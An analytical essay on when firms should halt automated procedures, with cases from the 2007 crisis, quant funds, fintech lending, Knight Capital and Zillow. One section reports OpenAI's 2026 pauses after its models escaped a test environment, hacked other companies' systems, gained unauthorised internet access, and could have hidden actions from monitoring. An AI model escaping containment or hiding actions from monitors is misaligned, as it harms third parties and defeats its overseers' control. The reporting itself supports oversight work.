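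Two firms protected themselves or others by departing from their routines. One was the investment bank Goldman Sachs, whose mortgage desk lost small amounts of money ten days in a row in December 2006. David Viniar, the chief financial officer, called traders and risk managers to a meeting on 14 December to review the firm's positions. The traders thought the market would get worse before it got better, and Viniar decided to get "closer to home", meaning to cut the firm's exposure.

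Ten losing days in a row are weak evidence that a market has turned. If a desk is equally likely to gain or lose each day, a run that long will happen by chance in about one year in nine, and a firm with many desks will see one more often. The losses were a good reason to hold a meeting, but too weak to justify leaving the market without one. Goldman also had Clayton's reports. Over the 18 months to June 2007, 23% of the loans Clayton reviewed for Goldman failed the review. Goldman had reason to think that mortgage securities were more likely to fall than rise, though it did not know that a financial crisis was coming, and it could reverse its decision at little cost if they didn't fall.

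Goldman judged the mortgage market well but used that judgment for its own benefit. Besides cutting its exposure, it made an intensive effort through 2007 to profit from the collapse by betting against subprime mortgages, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. It also kept selling mortgage securities to clients, including some that the subcommittee says contained poor-quality assets and had begun to lose value. Many of these clients suffered substantial losses.

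By the summer of 2007, the losses were spreading. Two hedge funds run by the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in June, and two German managers had stopped withdrawals from similar funds by early August, according to *Sovereigns step in as ABS funds reel*. Three funds run by the French bank BNP Paribas held securities backed by loans, including US subprime mortgages. Their total value fell from €2.075 billion on 27 July to €1.593 billion on 7 August, mostly because investors were withdrawing their money, according to International Business Times' *BNP freezes $2.2 bln of funds over subprime*.

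Trading in some of the funds' securities stopped almost completely on 6 August. On 9 August, BNP Paribas announced that it had suspended the funds, effective 7 August. The bank said it was "impossible to value certain assets fairly regardless of their quality or credit rating", as quoted in RTÉ's *BNP suspends funds over sub-prime*.

A fund can't treat its investors fairly if it can't value its assets. Suppose a fund has 1,000 units and lists its assets at €100,000, or €100 a unit, but buyers would now pay only €95,000. If the holders of 200 units leave at €100 each, the fund has €75,000 left for the other 800 units, or €93.75 each. The investors who stay cover the overpayment to those who left, so everyone has a reason to leave early. BNP Paribas (2007) gave equal treatment of investors as a reason for the suspension.

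BNP Paribas acted because it no longer trusted any price, so it didn't need to know whether the securities were overpriced, or by how much. Goldman could act only because it had a view on which way prices would go. BNP Paribas also promised to end the suspension when trading returned, and to report to investors within a month if trading didn't return.

Trading was slow to return, so BNP Paribas developed another way to price the securities and reopened all three funds by 30 August. It reported that the last fund to reopen had lost 1.21% of its value per unit since 7 August, and that none of the fund's securities had defaulted or been downgraded. These small losses are weaker evidence that the assets were sound than the bank took them to be, because it had helped design the method that produced the new prices, and the worst of the crisis was still a year away. But the bank had suspended the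 funds because the lack of trading left it unable to price the securities, which could happen even if they were sound.

The announcement did harm others. Banks across Europe took it as a sign that nobody could value these securities, and they became reluctant to lend to each other. The European Central Bank lent them about €95 billion the same day.

### The dispute over interest rates

Some economists trace the housing boom to another departure from a procedure. John Taylor of Stanford University had proposed a rule for setting the Federal Reserve's main interest rate:

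interest rate = 1 + 1.5 × inflation + 0.5 × output gap

The Taylor rule recommends an interest rate based on inflation and the output gap, which is the percentage by which the economy is producing more or less than it can sustain. The rule was never binding, but it described the Federal Reserve's decisions in the 1980s and 1990s fairly well. The Fed cut its rate to 1% in June 2003 and kept it there for a year. In 2007, Taylor argued that rates would have been much higher from 2002 onwards if the Fed had followed the rule, and that this would have prevented much of the boom in housebuilding.

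Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006, replied in 2010 that Taylor should have used forecast inflation in the rule instead of current inflation, because policy takes time to work. Bernanke used officials' forecasts, which were lower. If current inflation is 2.5%, forecast inflation is 1.5%, and output is 1% below what the economy can sustain, the rule gives an interest rate of 4.25% using current inflation and 2.75% using the forecast. By Bernanke's calculation, the Federal Reserve had stayed fairly close to the rule.

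Bernanke also argued that differences in monetary policy explained only about 5% of the differences in house price growth among rich countries. Taylor had pointed to evidence that, within Europe, housebuilding grew most where interest rates were furthest below the rule, as in Spain. Both findings can be true, because one is about prices and the other is about construction. In *Dissenting Statement*, commission members Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas point out that credit also became too cheap in Europe and in commercial property. They argue that the main explanation should be common to the United States and Europe.

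Low rates probably contributed to the boom, but they can't account for the worst loans. The Federal Reserve raised its rate from 1% in June 2004 to 5.25% in June 2006, and the loans with the highest default rates were made in 2005 and 2006. Taylor can reply that the boom had its own momentum by then, but that doesn't explain why lenders stopped asking borrowers to prove their incomes. The commission blames the Federal Reserve for that too, because it had the power to set prudent standards for mortgage lending and did not use it.

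### What people could see in 2006

By the end of 2005, two years after lenders made the last of the 2003 loans, anyone with the data could have seen that 11.9% of those loans had defaulted. The old model had predicted 6.9%, so borrowers were doing much worse than their scores implied. Without that comparison, the default rate looked like good news, because it was down from 16.0% for the 2001 loans. A lender that refitted its model every year would have seen a smaller gap, of two or three points, because each update absorbed part of the deterioration. It is therefore useful to keep running an old version of a model after replacing it.

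By 2006, anyone who read the loan files, as Clayton's reviewers did, could also see that the loans were of poor quality. Washington Mutual's high-risk loans were already defaulting at high rates that year. According to HUD, the US housing department, the share of mortgages seriously behind on payments or entering foreclosure between late 2006 and mid-2007 was the highest since the industry's survey began.

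The size and timing of the fall in house prices were much harder to foresee. Rajan and colleagues cite research finding that analysts knew a fall would cause many foreclosures but thought one unlikely. Kiefer and Mayock cite a survey in which households' expectations for house prices were broadly accurate from 2003 to 2006 and far off only from 2007 on. Even in the summer of 2007, Bernanke and the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, were publicly saying that the damage would be contained. The commission was right that there had been warnings, but most concerned the quality of the loans rather than when the losses would come or how far they would spread.

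Stopping a type of loan too early is expensive, but stopping too late can cost more. Suppose a lender earns $1 million a month from the loans until house prices start falling, and then loses $10 million a month. Stopping a year too early costs it $12 million and stopping two months too late costs $20 million, so it should be willing to stop well before it is sure that prices are about to fall. But a manager who stopped in 2004 would have had to explain two years of missing profits while competitors grew. Citigroup's chief executive, Charles Prince, described this pressure in July 2007 when he said that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance".

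A partial retreat is easier to defend. Goldman could cut its exposure in December 2006 and rebuild it in January if the traders were wrong. A lender could have gone back to requiring proof of income. It would have lost some customers but stayed in business whether or not house prices fell.

### Who had the authority to stop

Clayton's reviewers knew the loans best but had no power over them. Beal testified that their job did not include telling clients which loans to buy. Johnson said afterwards, "We could have... stopped the factory from producing", but Clayton could have done so only by persuading a bank or a rating agency to act on its findings. The banks could have refused loans and the agencies could have refused ratings, but both earned more by going ahead.

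Viniar, Goldman's chief financial officer, could act on ten days of small losses because the firm valued its positions daily and he could overrule the mortgage desk. BNP Paribas's managers could suspend the funds because the regulations allowed it. In both firms, the people who saw the problem could within days reach someone with the authority to act.

If the hypothetical lender started selling its loans, it should treat the change as a possible regime shock, even if its applicants looked the same as before. It could keep a random share of the loans on its own books. In the earlier example, a little over 11% would be enough to make the underwriter's phone calls worthwhile. The lender should also keep tracking overridden loans after selling them and show buyers the results.

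The lender would also have to decide who could stop the sales. It could let the credit officer who approves overrides suspend purchases or sales for a few days without anyone else's consent, since that officer already sees the waivers and earns nothing from the loans. The head of sales would be a poor choice, and so would an outside reviewer whose reports the head of sales could ignore.

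## Deciding whether to halt, slow down or continue

A credit officer with the power to suspend loans will rarely be sure that conditions have changed. How sure the officer needs to be depends on how much harm would come from halting needlessly and how much from continuing for too long.

### The halting test

Let *p* be the probability that the regime has changed, *L* the amount the lender loses each week by continuing if it has, and *G* the gain it forgoes each week by halting if it hasn't. The expected cost of continuing is *pL* and the expected cost of halting is (1 − *p*)*G*, so the lender should halt when

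*p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*)

This applies the test for a single override to a week of cases. If *G* = 1 and *L* = 9, the threshold is 10%, so the lender should halt when the probability that something is wrong is 15%. Most halts at that level will turn out to have been unnecessary, but they are still the right decision given the odds.

The ratio of *L* to *G* depends on how bad the shock would be. At the usual 2% default rate, the invented lender earns an average of $250 per loan to borrowers scoring 700–749.

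| Default rate after the shock | Average loss per loan | Halt if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $125 | 67% |
| 6% | $250 | 50% |
| 10% | $750 | 25% |
| 22% | $2,250 | 10% |

The lender can tolerate a lot of doubt about a mild shock but very little about a severe one. If the officer thinks default rates of 6% and 22% are equally likely after a shock, the average loss is $1,250 and the threshold is 17%, which is much closer to the threshold for a severe shock than for a mild one.

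The officer can partly calculate *p* from the early defaults that the lender already counts. Suppose a mild shock, which raises early defaults from 20 a month to 30, has a one-in-120 chance of starting in any month. If the count otherwise varies only by chance, a month with 31 early defaults raises the probability of a shock to about 10%. If the next two months have 29 and 33, the probability rises to 39% and then 95%. With a threshold of 67%, the lender should stop after the third bad month.

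### What moves the threshold

A lender can't take back a loan made this week, so *L* has to include defaults two years from now. The forgone gain may be easier to recover. If half of the applicants would wait a week for an answer, *G* halves, and a threshold of 10% falls to about 5%. But if dealers who get no bids for a week take their customers elsewhere for a month, the halt costs four weeks of gains, and the threshold rises to 31%.

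A pause is worth more if the lender can use it to learn something. Suppose missed payments would take 35 weeks to reveal the shock, but the lender could find out in one week by pausing to check its data and phone borrowers. Pausing risks one week's gain to avoid 35 weeks of losses, so the threshold falls from 10% to 1/(1 + 35 × 9), or about 0.3%. But if staff can make the same checks while the software keeps approving loans, the pause saves only one week of losses and the threshold is 10% again.

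Halting can also stop the lender from learning, because it no longer sees first payments on new loans. It may do better to keep making a few loans. Suppose the probability of a shock is 20%, with *G* = 1 and *L* = 9, and that five weeks of new loans will reveal whether the regime has changed. The table shows the lender's results over 20 weeks if it then stops lending when the regime has changed and lends in full when it hasn't.

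| Choice for the first five weeks | Regime has changed | Regime hasn't changed | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lend in full | −45 | 20 | 7 |
| Lend a tenth as much | −4.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| Halt, and learn nothing for all 20 weeks | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a tenth of its usual volume, the lender would make about 125 of these loans in five weeks. A rise in the default rate from 2% to 22% would be easy to notice, because the lender could expect 27 or 28 defaults instead of two or three. If the rate had risen to only 6%, it could expect seven or eight, and it would often draw the wrong conclusion from so few loans.

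If the lender would learn nothing by continuing at a lower volume, it should either lend in full or stop, because halving the volume halves both *L* and *G* and leaves the threshold the same. Lending less can still make sense if the lender can choose which loans to cut. If the shock has hit restaurant workers, refusing them may remove most of the losses and little of the gain.

Borrowing can greatly increase *L*. Suppose an investment fund started with $100 million of its own, borrowed several times as much, and has lost $20 million. If it keeps its positions, it has a 90% chance of recovering the $20 million and a 10% chance of losing the remaining $80 million. With *G* = 20 and *L* = 80, the threshold is 20%. The 10% chance of loss is below that, so the fund should keep its positions. But a fund that fails also loses its future profits. If those are worth $200 million, *L* is 280 and the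 threshold falls to about 7%, so the fund should reduce its positions.

### The quantitative funds in August 2007

A group of investment funds faced this choice in the week of 6 August 2007. They used computer models to pick shares, buying those rated highly and selling short those rated poorly. (To sell short is to borrow a share and sell it, hoping to buy it back for less.) If the whole market rose or fell, the gains and losses would roughly cancel out. From Monday to Thursday, some of the most successful of these funds reported record losses.

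*What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2008) collects fund losses reported in newspapers at the time. A fund run by Highbridge Capital Management had lost 18% for the month by August 8. The largest fund at Tykhe Capital had lost about 20%, and one at Goldman Sachs lost more than 30% in a week.

Khandani and Lo think that one or more large funds had to sell quickly, probably because a lender demanded more collateral or the owner wanted to reduce risk. They suspect that the trouble began outside the stock market. Many funds used similar models and held similar shares, so one fund's sales pushed down the prices of what the others owned. When that fund bought back the shares it had sold short, their prices rose, which hurt other funds that had also shorted them.

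Borrowing turned those losses into more selling. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own and holds $500 million of shares, five times as much. If the shares fall by 4%, it loses $20 million, which leaves it with $80 million of its own and $480 million of shares, six times as much. To get back to five times, it has to sell $80 million of shares, a sixth of its holdings. That sale lowers prices again, and other funds have to sell too.

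The evidence for this account is indirect, because funds keep their trades secret. Khandani and Lo simulated portfolios built from five well-known ways of rating shares, such as comparing a company's price with its accounts or following recent price movements. In July, the three that favoured shares that looked cheap steadily lost money while the two that followed trends gained, which suggests that someone was already selling. They then used data on about 805 million trades to time the larger sales, and found a short burst on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on 6 August, from the market's opening until 1 p.m.

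Khandani and Lo also simulated a simple form of market-making, which is buying from people in a hurry to sell and selling to people in a hurry to buy. The simulated strategy bought shares that had just fallen and sold shares that had just risen. It made money before and after that week but lost money during it, and did better the longer it held each position. They infer that market-makers cut back from 8 August, leaving the funds with fewer buyers.

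On Friday 10 August, the strategies rebounded strongly. A fund that had sold on Thursday kept its losses and missed much of the recovery. Khandani and Lo call their explanation "speculative" and "tentative", but the rebound supports it. If the companies had become worth less, there would have been no reason for their share prices to recover so quickly.

Halting was more expensive for these funds than it would be for the car lender. The lender can stop making loans and keep the ones it has. A fund that wants to reduce its risk has to sell its holdings, and that week other funds' sales had already pushed prices down. Each sale also raised the losses of everyone still holding similar shares. The halting test leaves out those losses if each fund counts only its own gains and losses.

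Managers couldn't tell from their models that the losses were temporary. In a note of 9 August that Khandani and Lo cite, the analyst Rothman attributed the losses to funds selling off borrowed positions. Rothman later argued that most risk models had understated the danger because they didn't allow for the funds' effect on one another. A manager who knew how many rivals held the same shares therefore had useful private information and a reason to expect a recovery, but nobody could know how many more days the selling would last.

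### What Renaissance did

The best-known story from that week is about Medallion, a fund run by Renaissance Technologies. It lost almost $1 billion, around a fifth of the fund, in a few days, according to a 2016 Bloomberg article quoted in The Reformed Broker's blog post *The Billion-Dollar Lesson*. The firm's executives feared that the fund would not survive and were about to start selling when the market rebounded. Medallion finished the year up 85.9%. According to Bloomberg, the executives learned the lesson "Don't mess with the models."

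The journalist Gregory Zuckerman gives a different account in *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), a book based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In this version, Renaissance's founder, Jim Simons, did cut the fund's positions, although some colleagues wanted to let the model run. He reasoned that the fund had to survive first and could buy the positions back later. The selling stopped as the market recovered.

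The accounts differ on whether Renaissance sold before the rebound, and outsiders can't settle this without its trading records. Its leaders didn't simply trust the model in either account. In Bloomberg's version, the good result depended on the rebound coming on Friday instead of the following week.

The lesson also comes from a survivor. Suppose 100 funds lose a fifth of their money, all of them hold on, and 20 go bust. Reporters later interview the managers of the other 80, who all say that holding on worked. Khandani and Lo write that several similar funds collapsed that summer. Their paper doesn't show which of those had followed their models to the end and which had sold too early, so the collapses don't prove the opposite lesson either.

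Even if holding on is usually right, a fund that always does it may eventually go bust. If each crash carries a 10% chance of ruin, only 59% of funds that hold on will survive five crashes. The Reformed Broker concedes that Renaissance's borrowing forced it to think about survival, but argues that for most investors, who don't borrow, giving up is "always a wrong move". This assumes that prices will recover, which didn't happen for investors who held on to the worst subprime mortgage securities in 2007.

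Medallion was also better able to wait than most hedge funds, whose outside investors may ask for their money back after a bad week and force the manager to sell. In an interview with the podcast host Ritholtz, Zuckerman confirmed that Medallion had long belonged only to Simons and Renaissance's employees.

The lesson is more convincing when it is limited to which shares to buy. Renaissance's model was very good at choosing them, earning an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988, according to Ritholtz. That is a strong reason not to override its choices on a hunch. But a fund can halve all its positions and still hold the shares its model chose. How much money to risk depends on whether the fund can survive a loss that isn't in the model's data, and Simons was entitled to make that decision.

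### Online lenders in March 2020

In March 2020, many online lenders to small businesses stopped lending just as more businesses asked for loans. Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz (2021), in *Why Did Small Business FinTech Lending Dry Up During the COVID-19 Crisis?*, studied a website that passes applications to dozens of these lenders. Applications were double those of a year earlier, and the applicants' credit scores were no worse. But for applicants with similar records, the chance of receiving an offer fell from 48.2% to 14.4% during the month. By the last week of March, the number of loans was 80.3% below its February level.

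This looks like an example of the halting test. The lenders had no past data on a shock like this. They didn't know their borrowers personally and took no collateral, so they couldn't easily tell which businesses would survive. If they stopped lending for this reason, they were judging their models.

Ben-David and colleagues test this against another explanation, that the lenders ran out of money. Unlike banks, online lenders have no deposits, so they borrow the money they lend or sell the loans to investors. When existing borrowers start missing payments, the lender may break the terms of its own borrowing. Some agreements also require that repayments go straight to investors once defaults reach a certain level, which leaves nothing for new loans.

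The two explanations predict different behaviour. A lender worried about risk should raise its prices and refuse the most exposed applicants first. Ben-David and colleagues found that offers fell more for restaurants and in places with more severe lockdowns, but these differences explained only a small part of the drop. The terms of the offers barely changed until the last week of March. Most lenders carried on at their February level and then abruptly stopped, and the chance of an offer fell about as much for strong applicants as for weak ones.

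The most direct test compares lenders' answers to the same application. Normally, a lender that specialises in risky borrowers is more likely to approve an application. In March, the cautious lenders kept making offers to applicants whom the less cautious lenders turned down. The applicants' risk can't explain this, because both kinds of lender were assessing the same businesses. The lenders with the riskiest existing loans also tended to drop out first, as they would if missed payments had cut off their funding. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that lack of money was the main cause and uncertainty a smaller one.

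Many of these halts were therefore closer to automatic stops, which the lenders' funders had written into contracts, than to decisions about whether the lenders' procedures still worked. A lender that wants to slow down in a crisis and keep learning from a few new loans has to arrange money in advance that its funders can't withdraw at the first sign of trouble.

The evidence doesn't show whether the lenders would have been right to stop if they had had the money to keep lending. Other kinds of US borrowers defaulted less than expected in 2020 because of government help, which suggests that some of the refused loans would have been profitable. But Ben-David and colleagues cite a study of personal loans in China, where online lenders expanded faster than banks during the pandemic and the online lenders' loans then performed badly.

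### Halts by rule and by judgment

Some organisations let a rule trigger the halt, so that nobody has to estimate *p* during a crisis. US stock exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close. They stop again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. These rules, called circuit breakers, halted trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, each time at the 7% level.

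A market-wide halt gives everyone time to find cash and buyers. The quantitative funds lacked that time in 2007, and some had their own halting rules that required them to sell after losses of a certain size. Khandani and Lo think these rules spread the losses. Unlike a rule that stops all trading at once, a rule that stops one fund's losses by selling hurts the other funds.

However, today's market-wide circuit breakers would not have helped in August 2007. They are triggered by falls in the S&P 500, which dropped only about 3% on its worst day that week. The funds lost money because some shares fell while others rose.

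Traders can also anticipate a rule. In January 2016, China's stock exchanges began halting trading for 15 minutes when an index fell 5% and closing for the day when it fell 7%. On 7 January, the index reached the 7% limit within minutes of trading resuming after the first halt, probably because investors rushed to sell before the market closed. Regulators dropped the scheme after four days.

The trading firm Knight Capital needed a rule for when to halt trading but didn't have one. On 1 August 2012, it installed new software incorrectly and flooded the market with unintended orders. The firm took about 45 minutes to stop them and lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new software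 from the servers where it was working, which made the problem worse.

Even if halting for an hour had cost Knight $1 million in lost business, it would have been justified once the probability of a fault this expensive reached about 0.2%. Nobody can judge a probability that precisely while losing $10 million a minute. An automatic limit on the value of the firm's orders could have stopped them without anyone knowing the cause.

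The property company Zillow had more time. It bought houses at prices based partly on its own forecasts, renovated them and sold them months later. In October 2021, it stopped signing new purchases for the rest of the year, blaming a backlog of renovations. Two weeks later, it announced that it would close the house-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff, after writing down the value of its houses by roughly $304 million. Its executives said that prices had differed from the forecasts in both directions by more than they had thought possible, and that expanding the business would put too much of the company's money at risk.

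No simple tripwire would have triggered this decision. A limit on losses would have missed the months when houses sold for more than Zillow expected, although those errors were also signs that the forecasts were unreliable. US house prices kept rising until mid-2022, so Zillow might have done better by waiting. That is weak evidence against halting, just as the rebound is weak evidence that Renaissance would have been right to hold on. Zillow halted because it no longer trusted its forecasts, and it had borrowed heavily to buy houses it couldn't sell quickly.

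### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI slowed its training in August 2026 and halted more of it in September. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the August measures followed a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked other companies' systems. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and test its safeguards. This approach works only if the smaller runs reveal problems that would appear in the large one, and larger models may behave in new ways.

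On 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff took about two and a half more hours to stop the run by hand, so detection took about a tenth of the total time.

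OpenAI then suspended training, evaluations and the use of tools by its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes its new halting system, which stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system also stops the output if it breaks down itself, so a failed shutdown mechanism should no longer leave a model running. The 35 seconds start only when someone decides to intervene, and a person who has seen an alert may still spend an hour working out whether it is serious.

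The alert may also never come if monitoring has gaps. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

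Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed, so the pause provided information as well as preventing harm. OpenAI did not resume training the model involved in the incident and planned a fresh run instead.

OpenAI both chose the conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them. It had promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as quoted by Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Confidence is a poor condition for a company that loses ground to competitors every week it waits. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, proposes a firmer requirement of written, structured evidence about safety before any frontier reinforcement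 learning run continues. Such evidence could cover the safeguards that OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described in November, which include sandboxed environments during research and close monitoring once staff use a model. An outside evaluator could check this evidence more easily than the company's confidence.

### Who should stop and who should restart

Many people should be able to pause a procedure briefly. The person who first sees a problem is often junior, and each extra approval adds delay. At Knight, ten minutes spent looking for an executive would have cost about $100 million.

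The more people who can halt a procedure, the more false alarms there will be, so each halt has to be cheap. Suppose ten employees of the invented lender can each suspend automatic approvals for two days, and each does so needlessly once every five years. If approvals earn the lender $100,000 a day, and half of the applicants wait while the rest go elsewhere, each needless halt costs $100,000. With two a year, that comes to $200,000 annually. If a week of corrupted credit data raised the default rate on 1,500 loans to 22%, the lender would lose about $3.4 million, so letting employees halt approvals would pay for itself if it prevented one such week every 16 years.

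Restarting a procedure should be harder than halting it. If any one of ten people can restart it, it will restart as soon as the most optimistic of them is satisfied. Suppose each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking that the fault has gone. If their errors are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will restart too early. If two named people must both agree, the chance is 1%. In practice, their errors will overlap because they read the same reports and talk to each other, so the second person should review the evidence separately.

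Circuit breakers can restart trading automatically because the pause lasts only 15 minutes and there is no fault to repair. The lender's software shouldn't restart on a timer, because the credit bureau may not have corrected its data by then. The lender could let any underwriter or credit officer halt automatic approvals for two working days, after which the head of credit would have to extend the halt or record why it is safe to end it. Someone whose pay doesn't depend on loan volume and who didn't carry out the repair should also have to agree to end it.

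## Deciding by hand and restarting the procedure

During a halt, the lender can stop lending or have underwriters decide applications by hand. Deciding by hand makes sense only if underwriters cope with the new conditions better than the software would. *Rise of the Machines* can't settle whether they do, because its experiment took place in stable times. The most direct evidence is Khoei's study of US car loans before and during the COVID-19 pandemic.

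### Underwriters and software in the pandemic

Khoei asked why many car lenders still employ underwriters if software does better in normal times. Between 2018 and 2022, Capital One and Ford's finance arm automated nearly all their decisions, while Nissan's finance arm made more than half by hand. Lenders that sell car loans to investors through public securities must report monthly on each loan, including whether software or a person approved it.

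Software gets the easier applications, so comparing all automated loans with all the others would be misleading. Khoei instead compared borrowers just above and below the credit scores at which a lender's use of automation jumped. These cutoffs were 720 at Nissan, and 660 and 700 at Volkswagen's finance arm. The comparison covers about 180,000 loans to borrowers within 20 points of a cutoff.

Crossing a cutoff raised the share of automated loans by only about 8 percentage points before the pandemic and 6 points after it began, so Khoei had to scale up the differences in defaults. Suppose software approves 30 of every 100 loans just below a cutoff and 36 just above it, and there are 0.6 more defaults per 100 loans just above it. If the six extra automated loans account for the whole difference, automation raised their default rate by 0.6/6, or 10 percentage points.

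| Default within | Gap between automated and other loans before the pandemic | Change in the gap afterwards | Average default rate near the cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 points | +3.6 points | 0.3% |
| 24 months | 0.5 points | +9.1 points | 1.4% |
| 36 months | 1.6 points | +14.3 points | 2.7% |

The gaps before the pandemic could all be due to chance. The later changes at 24 and 36 months are statistically significant, and the one at 12 months is borderline.

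Khoei's explanation is that underwriters became more careful while the software carried on as before. Compared with automated loans, the loans underwriters approved became smaller, both in dollars and relative to the car's value. They also seemed to become shorter, but that could be due to chance. The borrowers' incomes didn't change in a way that would explain the gap. Automated loans also began to carry higher interest rates, which may have caused some of the extra defaults.

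Khoei then compared lenders that automated everything with lenders that used both software and people, across 4.45 million loans. After the pandemic began, defaults at the fully automated lenders rose relative to the others by 1.2 points within 12 months, 1.9 within 24 and 2.6 within 36. The increase was largest among borrowers with low credit scores.

### How much the study shows

A rise of 14.3 points is very large compared with an average default rate of 2.7%, and it can't apply to all the automated loans. They made up at least a third of the loans near the cutoffs, so if each had been 14.3 points more likely to default, the overall default rate after the pandemic began would have been at least 4.8%. The actual rate was below 2.7%. The estimate can therefore apply only to the few borrowers whose applications went to software because they were just above a cutoff. It is also imprecise,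 with a margin of error from about 2.5 to 26 points.

The estimates for loan terms are even harder to believe. Taken literally, they imply that automated loans became 69% larger than comparable loans approved by underwriters and covered an extra 57% of the car's value. These estimates come from scaling up small differences, which also scales up any errors in them.

The general fall in defaults could be one source of error. Before the pandemic, 3.5% of borrowers just above the cutoffs defaulted within 36 months, compared with 4.8% of those just below, a difference of 1.3 points. If defaults had then halved on both sides, the difference would have shrunk to 0.65 points. In Khoei's published equation, defaults vary with credit scores in the same way throughout, so the 0.65-point drop could be counted as an effect of automation. Dividing it by the 6-point rise in automation would give an apparent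 effect of about 11 points, even if neither the software nor the underwriters had changed.

The comparison across lenders has a similar weakness. Before the pandemic, 8.3% of loans from lenders that used both methods defaulted within 36 months, compared with 2.2% at fully automated lenders. If defaults had fallen by 40% everywhere, the first group's rate would have fallen by 3.3 points and the second's by 0.9, making the automated lenders look 2.4 points worse. Khoei allows for changes over time among borrowers with similar scores and incomes, which should remove much of this effect, but perhaps not all of it.

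The study gives some reason to think that underwriters adapted better than software, but no reliable estimate of how much better. Khoei could strengthen the study by letting the relation between scores and defaults change when the pandemic began, and by repeating the test at scores where automation doesn't jump, such as 740. The method should find no effect there. Results from more than two lenders would help. Profit figures would also help, because underwriters can reduce defaults by refusing more good borrowers. The best evidence would come from a lender that was already assigning some applications to underwriters at random when a shock arrived.

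### Too few underwriters, and out of practice

Even lenders that trusted their underwriters more in 2020 couldn't give them much more work. Khoei reports that lenders using both methods moved only about 2.6% of their loans from software to people. Underwriters were already busy, and new ones take a long time to train. The fully automated lenders had no underwriters.

Suppose the invented lender has 12 underwriters, who each decide 125 referred applications a month, or 1,500 in total. If they work longer hours and skip minor checks, they might manage 250 each, or 3,000 in total. If the lender halted the procedure, they would have 10,000 to decide. The lender needs to choose in advance which 3,000 to take first. It could start with applications from existing customers, whose payment records it can check without a credit bureau.

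The underwriters may also be out of practice. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how automating an industrial plant can add to its operators' problems. The designers automate normal running and leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. The operator then needs manual skill to steady the process and mental skill to work out what went wrong. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, while a novice keeps overshooting. Bainbridge points out that physical skills deteriorate without use, so automation takes away the practice the operator will need when it fails.

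The lender's underwriters decide files every day, but only those with scores from 600 to 699. They rarely see an ordinary good application, so they may lose their sense of what one looks like. If the lender halted the procedure, most of their files would be of a kind they hadn't decided for years.

Recent evidence that experts lose skill in this way is limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, found only one direct study. Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI. In the three months before their clinics introduced an AI that points out suspicious growths, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures. In the three months afterwards, the figure fell to 22.4%.

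*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets out the objections to this study. The patients differed between the two periods in ways that affect how many growths they had. The doctors' detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if they had lost skill. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to forget how to find growths.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), an experiment with 354 people, had stronger controls but a simpler task. Participants solved 15 fraction problems, and 191 of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that would give the answer if asked. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. Those who had used it did worse on these and were less persistent than those who had worked alone. This shows the effect of missing practice within one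 session, which isn't the same as losing a skill built over years. But the sudden removal resembles a halt, and the lender should expect its underwriters to perform worst in their first days without the software.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) argues that how people use an assistant also matters, and that designs should leave people to do the thinking they will later need to do alone. Under such a design, an underwriter would decide before seeing the score.

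The lender could keep its underwriters in practice by giving them a random 5% of the files that the software would normally decide. That is 425 files a month, enough work for three or four more underwriters, and at $50 a file it would cost $255,000 a year. With 16 underwriters, the lender could decide 4,000 applications a month instead of 3,000 while the software was halted. If it approved 600 of the extra 1,000 and earned $250 on each loan, it would gain $150,000 a month. The software would have to be halted for nearly two months every year for the extra capacity alone to cover the cost.

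The better reasons for the 5% are practice and evidence. If underwriters approved 300 of those files each month, the lender would have 900 loans after three months to compare with the software's. Suppose a shock raised early defaults to 6% on automated loans but only 3% on the underwriters' loans. The lender would see about 27 early defaults among the 900 instead of the 54 expected at the software's rate, a difference that chance could hardly explain. It would then have much better evidence than Khoei's for deciding by hand.

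As a cheaper supplement, underwriters and other staff who might have to help them could practise on closed files from an earlier recession. They would find out straight away which borrowers had repaid, instead of waiting two years.

### Overlays as a middle course

Much of what the underwriters in Khoei's study seem to have done, such as lending less against each car, didn't require reading individual files. A lender that knows roughly how its software is going wrong can make such a change through an overlay, keep the software running and have its underwriters review only the unclear cases.

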